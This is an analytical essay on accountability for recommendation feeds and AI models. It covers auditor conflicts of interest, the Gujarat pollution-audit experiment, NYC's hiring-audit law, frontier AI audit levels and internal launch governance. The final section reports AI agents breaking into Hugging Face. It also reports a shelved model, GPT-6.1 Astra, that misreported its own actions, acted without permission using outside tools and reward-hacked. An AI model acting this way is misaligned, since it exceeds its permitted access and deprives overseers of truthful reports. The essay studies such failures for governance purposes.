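Narrowing one of the two legal protections can strengthen the other. Section 230 covers what other people say. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a ten-year-old who died after the app promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to her, a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and therefore fell outside Section 230. That ruling helps people who want to sue over a ranking, but treating a ranking as the company's own speech also gives the company a better argument under the First Amendment. Until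 the Supreme Court settles how far each protection extends, companies can reasonably hope to defeat orders to change their rankings.

A settlement avoids the constitutional question because the company consents. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* reports the criticism that some of the settlement's terms would be unconstitutional if a legislature imposed them. Limits on hours seem easier to defend than limits on what a feed may recommend, because they apply regardless of content. But the plan for the rest of the industry has a weakness, because if TikTok and YouTube refuse to sign, the states may be unable to impose by law everything that Meta accepted voluntarily.

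### Proof of harm

Meta also disputes that social media has caused the decline in young people's mental health. Its expert witnesses in New Mexico said that studies do not definitively establish that it has. Poverty, violence, isolation and many other things affect teenagers too, and unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more.

Zachary Ward, the state's expert in health and decision science, estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 who had at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He combined published research with a 2023 survey of students and adjusted for other influences that the survey recorded, but he could not adjust for influences that nobody recorded. The estimate also covers all social media, so it does not show how much harm came from Meta or from the way Meta ranks posts.

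Biedscheid found Ward's analysis reasonable and Meta's experts too restrictive. He was deciding whether, as a legal matter, Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of the crisis, even if other causes contributed. The evidence that the platforms caused some harm is stronger than the evidence for the 21% figure. This uncertainty matters for deterrence, because a company that has to pay for more harm than it caused may withdraw features people value, such as the online communities that isolated teenagers rely on.

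Waiting for conclusive proof also gives Meta a reason to withhold evidence, because it holds much of the data that could settle the question and would pay nothing until outsiders proved their case. The New Mexico order partly corrects this by requiring Meta to maintain its research programmes and by letting university oversight boards, rather than Meta, decide which researchers qualify. The $375 million penalty mostly avoids the dispute over how much of the state's depression the risks explain, because it punished Meta for misleading people about those risks.

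### Small services

Rules written with Meta in mind may be harder on smaller companies. Checking users' ages, having the method tested every year and paying for audits all cost money even before a service has any teenage users. If this came to $5 million a year, it would be 0.0025% of Meta's revenue but 10% of the revenue of a firm that takes in $50 million. AEI lists the complaint that the settlement is "regulatory capture via litigation", the same charge that David Sacks made against common rules for AI companies.

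The settlement partly answers this objection. It waits only for Snap, TikTok, YouTube and any newcomer that reaches 5 million American teenagers a month and averages 30 minutes of use a day among them. Messaging services, video games and AI chatbots do not count. In Europe, the 45 million threshold similarly exempts small platforms from the strictest duties. A drawback of such thresholds is that teenagers who run out of time on the large apps may move to a small one with fewer safeguards.

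A law that bound every service would close that escape route, but it would need lighter duties for small firms to avoid protecting Meta from new competitors. Hiding like counts and silencing notifications at night cost a small company little. Age checks cost more and require users to give up some privacy, so they are the requirement a legislature would have most reason to limit to large platforms.

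## Auditing and who pays the auditor

A limit on notifications or night-time use changes little unless somebody can check whether the company follows it. Regulators often leave this check to an independent auditor, an outside party that examines the company against stated criteria. In most markets, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Meta pays the auditor of its settlement too, although the states help choose that auditor.

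### How an audit can find less than is there

Suppose a video platform has to show that its feed does not harm teenagers' sleep, and hires an auditor to check. The platform can influence every step of the audit without asking anyone to lie.

The auditor first needs criteria for a pass. It is harder for a company to show that teenagers sleep as long as they did before they joined its platform than to show that it has a documented process for considering sleep. An auditor who proposes the harder test may lose the job to one who proposes the easier test.

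The auditor then decides how much access to request. It could study records of when teenagers use the app, read internal research and interview engineers, or settle for slides that the company prepared. Asking for more takes time, and the client can always reply that the material is confidential.

The auditor runs tests on accounts it picks at random or on a sample the company supplies. A company that knows the date of a test can behave well that day. If the fee is fixed, every extra test reduces the auditor's profit.

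An audit report can describe the same result as "a serious failure to protect children" or as "an opportunity to strengthen controls", and the client usually comments on a draft. The platform may then face a fine, have to fix the problem, or face no consequence. The auditor risks losing the client, who can hire someone else the next year.

Suppose the auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from this client, and a harsh report would cut its chance of keeping the client from 90% to 50%. A harsh report would therefore cost the auditor 0.4 × $200,000 = $80,000 in expected profit next year. If exposure as a dishonest auditor would cost it $1 million, softening the report is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 8%. Many auditors would never make this calculation, but they may still come to share the client's view without noticing.

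### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether a different arrangement helps comes from Indian factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat.

Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat, India, to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. Plants hired and paid their own auditors, at an average price of about 24,000 rupees ($480). Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

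The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover honest work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
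4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also rechecked some plants under the old rules, without telling their auditors that this might happen. The table shows how often readings for particulates (soot and dust) fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
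|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but in the rechecks, 59% did. Across all pollutants, the share of readings that passed was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the rechecks. The new rules cut that excess by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result.

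The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution (0.30), and the fall in air pollution (0.05) could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants account for part of the average fall, which shrinks to 0.11 when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

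The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Accurate information changed behaviour where a penalty was likely to follow. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They could not test each part of the reform separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, and they expect the parts to depend on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned, and if auditors were not randomly assigned, those known for leniency would win customers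 even with rechecks.

Gujarat adopted only some of the reforms the researchers tested. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but had still not begun on-site rechecks by 2019. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. By the researchers' reasoning, a scheme without rechecks gives auditors less reason to be honest than the one they tested.

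### From chimneys to software

Duflo and colleagues believe auditors face this conflict of interest in every market where clients hire them, but warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The conflict surely exists in software, but the same remedy is less certain to work there, because Gujarat had a legal limit in milligrams, a standard measurement method, and a second team that could repeat the measurement ten days later. There is no such unit for whether a feed serves its users, and the operator may have changed the model before a second team arrives.

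Rechecking should work best for narrow statistical tests. If an auditor reports how often a hiring program recommends men and women, a second auditor with the same data should get the same numbers. Rechecking would be much less reliable for judgements, such as whether a company took reasonable care.

Random assignment also becomes harder when an auditor needs months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for more than a year because learning a client's books is expensive. Auditors of large AI companies would probably need assignments of that length too.

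### New York's hiring law

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must hire an independent auditor every year. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool recommends people of different sexes and races. If it recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 30/40 = 0.75. American employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

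For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents as a job seeker would, about five months after the law took effect. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have an audit it prefers to hide. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate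 the law.

The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all of them showed ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools are fair or that employers with worse ratios did not publish them. Publishing a bad ratio might help someone bring a discrimination case against the employer. Most employers also lease their tools, and an auditor working for the employer typically cannot see the vendor's model or training data.

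Published audits remained rare. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits, and audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

An official review in December 2025 suggested that some employers who stayed silent were in fact violating the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the city's agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

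Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. If the city catches one violation in 18, the expected fine falls to about $30,000. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would raise the expected fine for staying silent, but employers would still decide how much weight to give a tool, which determines whether the law covers it.

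### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, as *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) sets out. Each platform selects and pays its own auditor. Accounting and consulting firms have done much of the auditing.

The auditor must give one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the report must also recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the text of the law in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform must then correct the deficiencies, describe the measures it took in an implementation report and be re-evaluated, as *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains. New York's law does not require such follow-up after a bad result.

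The audit criteria are the weak point. Each platform writes a yearly assessment of the "systemic risks" it creates, including risks to fundamental rights, and the auditor examines whether the platform has met its obligations. An auditor can easily confirm that a complaints form exists, but needs a method to judge whether a platform has properly assessed its effect on children's rights. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) criticises the lack of any methodological framework for this.

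The detailed rules for these audits, which the European Commission adopted in October 2023, require auditors to consider the risks that a platform breaks the law, that its own controls miss the breach, and that the auditor misses it too. These categories help an auditor decide where to look, but they don't define an adequate assessment. Without a shared standard, an auditor may use the platform's own definition, and a "positive" opinion may mean different things for different companies.

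### What auditors of frontier AI need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing frontier AI companies. They want auditors to examine whole companies as well as single models, and to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. They define four levels of assurance, which describe how much an audit can establish. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

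| Level | Duration and cost | Basis for the findings | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Largely the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Mostly evidence the auditor gathers | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Access to nearly everything | Very sophisticated deception |
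| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, several teams, surprise inspections | Unknown methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider level 3 very difficult and level 4 currently infeasible.

An auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers learns how it behaves in those tests. To find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed, the auditor needs a version without them. Records of computing use can reveal training runs the company never mentioned. Incident reports, minutes, decision logs and staff interviews show what the company knew and when.

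Those internal records matter most when a divergence lasts. An outsider could have measured the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update by talking to ChatGPT, but they would have needed staff messages and the A/B test results to learn that employees had doubts before the launch and that the winning version brought more users back each day.

Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors seldom have more than a few weeks to test a model, and often only days, and that companies sometimes update the model during a test and often won't promise not to train on the test questions. An assessor who wants early access to a developer's next model also has a reason not to embarrass that developer.

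A forum of evaluation organisations, founded in December 2025, produced a first set of standards, AEF-1. Under these standards, payment must not depend on an evaluator's findings, and evaluators should disclose their financial ties. Brundage and colleagues support these rules but consider them insufficient, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work.

They also propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect their work, like the American board that oversees financial auditors, which Congress set up after the Enron scandal. An audit's conclusions would lapse once the company changed the system enough to undermine them. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain business from compulsory audits, though their criticism of client-paid auditing partly conflicts with that interest.

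### Secrecy and cost

AI companies have good reasons to worry about giving auditors access. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without paying to develop it. An auditor who works for several rivals might carry ideas between them. Some tests also concern biological weapons or other subjects that nobody should publish in detail.

When one company considers buying another, a separate "clean team" may examine the confidential files and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could similarly protect confidential information by working on the company's premises or on monitored computers, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. The public could get a summary, while the board and sometimes a regulator get the full report. METR has already read the unredacted version of one company's safety document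 and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

Auditors need secrecy too, since a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to pass. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that hides the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Like other compliance costs, audit fees weigh most on small firms. A $1 million audit would take 5% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 million a year. Audits also take staff time and may delay a release. If audits are voluntary, only careful companies bear these burdens, which is an argument for making audits compulsory at the frontier.

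### The White House Accord

The United States has begun with a voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

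The six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, before standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). A company could meet the December deadline with an undemanding auditor, and the deadline alone does not ensure adequate access or a public report.

The accord could still help. An auditor inside the company may find problems that staff overlooked, and six companies using auditors at once will give the new profession work and experience. If the government later makes audits compulsory, it will be able to draw on that experience. But the companies would also have working relationships with auditors they chose, and a reason to defend them.

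### Who should choose and who should pay

The table compares the arrangements that have run so far with the third level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| | Who selects | Who pays | What the auditor sees | Who sees the result | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Plant | Plant | Plant on an agreed date | Plant and regulator | Regulator may fine or close the plant |
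| Gujarat, experiment | Random draw | Central pool | The same, with surprise rechecks | Plant and regulator | The same, and inaccurate auditors earn less |
| Local Law 144 | Employer | Employer | Selection rates | Anyone, if the employer posts it | No duty to change the tool |
| Digital Services Act | Platform | Platform | Internal data and risk assessments | Regulators, and the public in edited form | Correction and re-evaluation, possibly a fine |
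| Frontier AI, level 3 | Not settled | Someone other than the company | Nearly everything, continuously | Oversight body in full, public in summary | Depends on future rules |

No arrangement for auditing software yet combines an auditor the company did not choose, a fee it does not control, and surprise rechecks. The Digital Services Act comes closest in the consequences it attaches to audits, and it could require that auditors be assigned at random without changing what they examine.

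Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers, a regulator-run fund, large business customers or an industry levy could pay for audits instead, but they do not recommend one because there is little evidence on how well these work. An insurer wants an accurate estimate of the claims it may have to pay, so its auditor has a reason to investigate thoroughly. The insurer has much less reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim, such as a wrongful denial that a patient does not appeal or an evening that a teenager regrets.

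A levy could cover those harms too. A charge of 0.01% on Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion would raise about $20 million a year, enough for about twenty audits at $1 million each. But if Meta could choose among the auditors the levy paid for, auditors would still gain business from a reputation for leniency.

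## Who can stop a launch inside a company

Auditors usually examine products already in use. Before launch, employees who expect harm have to persuade whoever in the company decides whether to release the product. The OpenAI testers who thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o seemed slightly off could report their doubts but could not stop the launch.

### From a proposal to a decision

Companies differ in the details, but a change to a feed or a chat assistant typically goes through four steps:

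1. A product team proposes the change. The team usually has a target for the quarter, such as 2% more daily users.
2. The team runs an A/B test for a week or two. It watches the number it wants to raise and a few *guardrail metrics*, such as crashes or complaints, which the change must not make worse.
3. Specialists in law, privacy, security and safety review the change. A lawyer who says it is illegal can often stop it, but a researcher who says it will make teenagers unhappy can usually only advise.
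4. The executive in charge of the product decides. Reviewers who still object can appeal to someone more senior, who generally answers for growth as well.

The choice of guardrails determines who has to prove what. A change that raises use can go ahead unless somebody shows that it does harm, and harm to people's sleep or friendships rarely appears within two weeks. When use is itself a guardrail, people who propose a safety measure have to show that it won't reduce use much. For example, Facebook staff who wanted to slow chains of reshares had to show that doing so would not materially reduce "meaningful social interactions".

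OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out its procedure for models with dangerous capabilities. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Executives therefore decide even on the most serious risks. The framework covers severe harms such as cyberattacks, so a chatbot that flatters people would not trigger it.

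### What ethics staff told researchers

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed "ethics owners", employees of Silicon Valley companies whose job was to handle ethical problems across the business. They found three assumptions that limited this work. Engineers trusted that clever people like themselves would work out the right thing to do. Companies preferred problems that a tool or checklist could solve. And ethics had to be compatible with profit, so staff could propose only measures that the market would support.

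*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) drew on 26 interviews with people from 19 organisations. Many said their companies dealt with a problem only after customers or journalists had noticed it. Employees often did responsible AI work on top of their main job and got little credit for it in performance reviews.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and described three obstacles to ethics work. Work centred on product launches, so an ethical concern looked like a delay. Managers rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical improvements were hard to measure that way. Companies also reorganised their teams so often that ethics staff kept losing the colleagues they had won over. Because ethics staff had to rely on persuasion, each objection used up personal goodwill, and objecting was riskiest for people from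 marginalised groups.

These samples are small and consist largely of people who believe in the work and have reasons to be frustrated. A product manager might describe the same objections as vague, late or mistaken. The studies also cannot show how often the objectors were right. But the obstacles participants describe match what happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when testers had an impression to set against the product side's A/B test.

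### The risk of writing it down

An employee who documents harm also creates evidence that a court may later use against the company. The operator from the first section has a 10% chance of having to pay for $300 million of harm and expects to come out $70 million ahead. If an internal study confirmed the harm and raised that chance to 40%, the expected payment would be $120 million, more than the $100 million gain, and the operator would do better to change the objective. The study would then have cost the operator the $70 million it expected to make, although the public would be better off.

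The New Mexico judgment against Meta relied partly on the company's own presentations and internal estimates, so a company's internal research can be used against it in court. A company can respond by fixing the problems its researchers find or by doing less research. In a separate Tennessee trial, a former Facebook safety executive testified that Meta's definition of "problematic use" was deficient and lacked data, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*.

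Information can also stop before it reaches the person who decides. In August 2026, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, was asked in court about employees limiting his exposure to data on teenagers' safety. He replied that this was "news to me" (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). *Instagram CEO Denies Suppressing Teen Safety Data In Meta Trial* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he denied that Meta had concealed findings about its safety tools. If both answers are accurate, the findings never fully reached the people at the top, so they had nothing to hide.

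### Instagram's break reminder

The same trial, in a case four states brought against Meta in Oakland, included unusually specific testimony about "Take a Break", a safety feature Instagram introduced in 2021. It prompts people to pause for ten minutes after they have used the app for a set time, but at first they had to turn it on themselves.

George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023, had the job of measuring how many teenagers used the opt-in reminder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports that he put the figure at about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users. Volichenko testified that Meta considered switching the reminder on by default but refused because the trade-off with the app's core metrics was not desirable. Staff feared large declines in those metrics, and several levels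 of management would have had to explain to their superiors why they were "tanking the numbers".

His account shows how an objection can fail without anyone forbidding it. Suppose a proposal has to pass four managers, each of whom has a 70% chance of being willing to defend a drop in usage to the person above them. The chance that all four will is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so a top executive who is open to the idea may never hear it.

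Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the jury that "Take a Break" was "designed to fail" (AFP's *Meta safety tools 'designed to fail', former employee tells landmark US trial*, 2026). He also said that Meta would make no money if people stepped away from the product (Ortutay's *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*, 2026). Volichenko's testimony is better evidence on this feature because he worked on the team that measured it. It supports a less sinister reading than Béjar's, that Meta may have built the tool in good faith and then declined to pay to make it work.

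Meta rejected the accusations. Its lawyer Paul Schmidt told the jury there was no dispute that the company had recognised that people can struggle with social media use and had tried to develop tools to help. Mosseri said fewer people had used the feature than he had hoped and he wished Instagram had fixed it sooner (NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*, 2026). He also objected to the emphasis on low usage (Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*, 2026).

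The usage figures conflict. Stanciuc (2026), in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*, cites documents that put teenagers' use at 1.8%, nine times Volichenko's figure. The two figures may measure different things, such as turning on the reminder and taking the break. Both are far below the 35% of people who kept like counts hidden when Meta made that the default.

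Meta settled before the jury decided whom to believe. The settlement includes automatic pauses for teenagers, which are roughly what someone inside Instagram had proposed years earlier.

### Authority to block

The most direct remedy is to let a safety team stop a launch, including on qualitative evidence alone. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised something close to this. It said it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, and would act on qualitative signs even when A/B tests looked good.

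A veto shifts the burden of proof to the product team, which has to satisfy the objectors before it can launch. It also blocks some launches that would have done no harm. Suppose that testers block 10 launches in a year and are right about 4 of them. Each delay costs the company $5 million, and each bad launch would have done $50 million of harm to users. The veto prevents $200 million of harm and costs the company $50 million. But if the company would have had to pay for only a tenth of that harm, the veto saves it only $20 million, so it has a reason to appoint more lenient testers or limit what they can object to.

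People who can veto a launch need some protection from those they inconvenience. There is little direct evidence on how well such vetoes work in AI companies, since outsiders seldom learn about products that were never launched.

### Reporting lines separate from product teams

A safety reviewer who reports to the head of a product depends on that person for promotion. A separate reporting line to the chief executive or the board removes this dependence and lets the reviewer take bad news to them directly.

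Banks may be the best comparison. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that American banks performed better in the crisis when their chief risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive. The study was not an experiment, and well-run banks may choose that arrangement. The comparison also favors direct reporting, because a risk officer warns about losses that the bank itself would suffer, and a board has more reason to listen to that than to a warning about other people's losses.

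A separate team also needs resources. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control much more capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He said his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

### Pay that does not depend on use

If a manager's bonus depends on daily users, the manager loses money by agreeing to a safety measure that reduces them. Taking daily users out of the bonus formula removes that cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of teachers' bonuses supports this change.

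In February 2019 Facebook changed the criteria for employees' bonuses to include progress on major social problems. The following year it still chose the weaker demotion of posts that users called bad for the world, to avoid losing visits. One case cannot show that pay is unimportant, and the new criteria may have been too vague to affect anyone's behaviour. But managers also care about promotion, the share price and how their team compares with others, and employees who own shares still benefit from growth whatever their bonus depends on.

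### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee who loses the argument inside a company can take it outside, usually at considerable personal risk. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has reduced that risk for some employees by prohibiting developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly tell directors what has come through it, which makes it harder for executives to avoid learning about problems.

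Under SB 53, a large developer must also publish a safety framework and can be fined for failing to follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply. It covers released models and, in some cases, models that only OpenAI's staff use. For these internal models, the risk is that a model evades human oversight.

The protection is narrow. It covers employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law defines a catastrophe as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would not have protected Volichenko for reporting that Instagram had refused to switch on a break reminder, or a tester for reporting that a chatbot seemed too flattering. Other laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but launching a product that wastes people's time is usually legal.

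Evidence from other industries suggests that protecting whistleblowers may not be enough on its own. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined fraud cases at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their duties significantly changed. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. SB 53 offers no such reward, and a reward based on recovered money would be hard to design for harms that nobody has assigned a dollar value.

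### Corporate form

A company's directors are among the few people who can overrule its chief executive, and their duties depend on its legal form. Directors of an ordinary American company are expected to put shareholders' interests first. In a *public benefit corporation*, they must balance those interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors a legal defence if they turn down profit for the sake of safety, but the public cannot make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests, and shareholders normally elect the directors.

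Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, has tried to address the second problem with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. A director they choose can vote to delay a profitable model without fearing that investors will vote her out. However, large supermajorities of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and there is no public example of the Trust stopping a launch.

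In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the company's employees, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but could not keep him out without losing most of the staff.

When OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about safety decisions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, and directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, these commitments are stronger than what the public benefit corporation form alone provides. They still depend on the committee learning about a problem in time and being prepared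 to act against the management that informs it.

### OpenAI's promise and GPT-6.1 Astra

The first prominent public example of OpenAI blocking a launch over a model's behaviour came at the end of summer, sixteen months after the company's promise.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch |
| Summer 2026 | Paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models |
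| 3 September 2026 | Described an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it |
| 28 September 2026 | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 18 November 2026 | Described its safeguards from training to release |

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model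 After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that it is difficult to make a rigorous safety case for AI.

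By November OpenAI had a more settled procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a review before staff start using a research model, and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training is done offline. A job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds. The ability to halt a job quickly is useful, but it doesn't determine who will give the order when a launch date is near.

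Outside pressure clearly played a part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes its new safeguards to two developments, the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for such systems. A scandal could also have been very expensive at that point, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, as was Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

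Pressure can work by changing a company's incentives. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned OpenAI an extra $40 million before a better model replaced it, but carried a 10% chance of an incident that cost the company $1 billion. The expected cost of $100 million would exceed the gain, so shelving the model would make financial sense. The actual gain was probably limited too. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Customers already had something new, and the company expected its later models to be more capable still.

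The faults, like reward hacking, also happened to be ones that paying customers dislike, unlike flattery. If the same $40 million came from a model that was too agreeable, with a 1% chance of a billion-dollar bill, the expected cost would be $10 million, so the incentive would favour the launch.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that alignment tests can now stop a finished model at OpenAI, which had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025. It is weaker evidence that the company has kept the harder part of its promise, because Astra failed tests that produce scores. Nobody outside OpenAI has yet seen misgivings that testers could not quantify lead the company to reject a model that users preferred. OpenAI could make this easier to judge by publishing, some months after each launch, how many reviewers objected, what they objected to and who overruled them.
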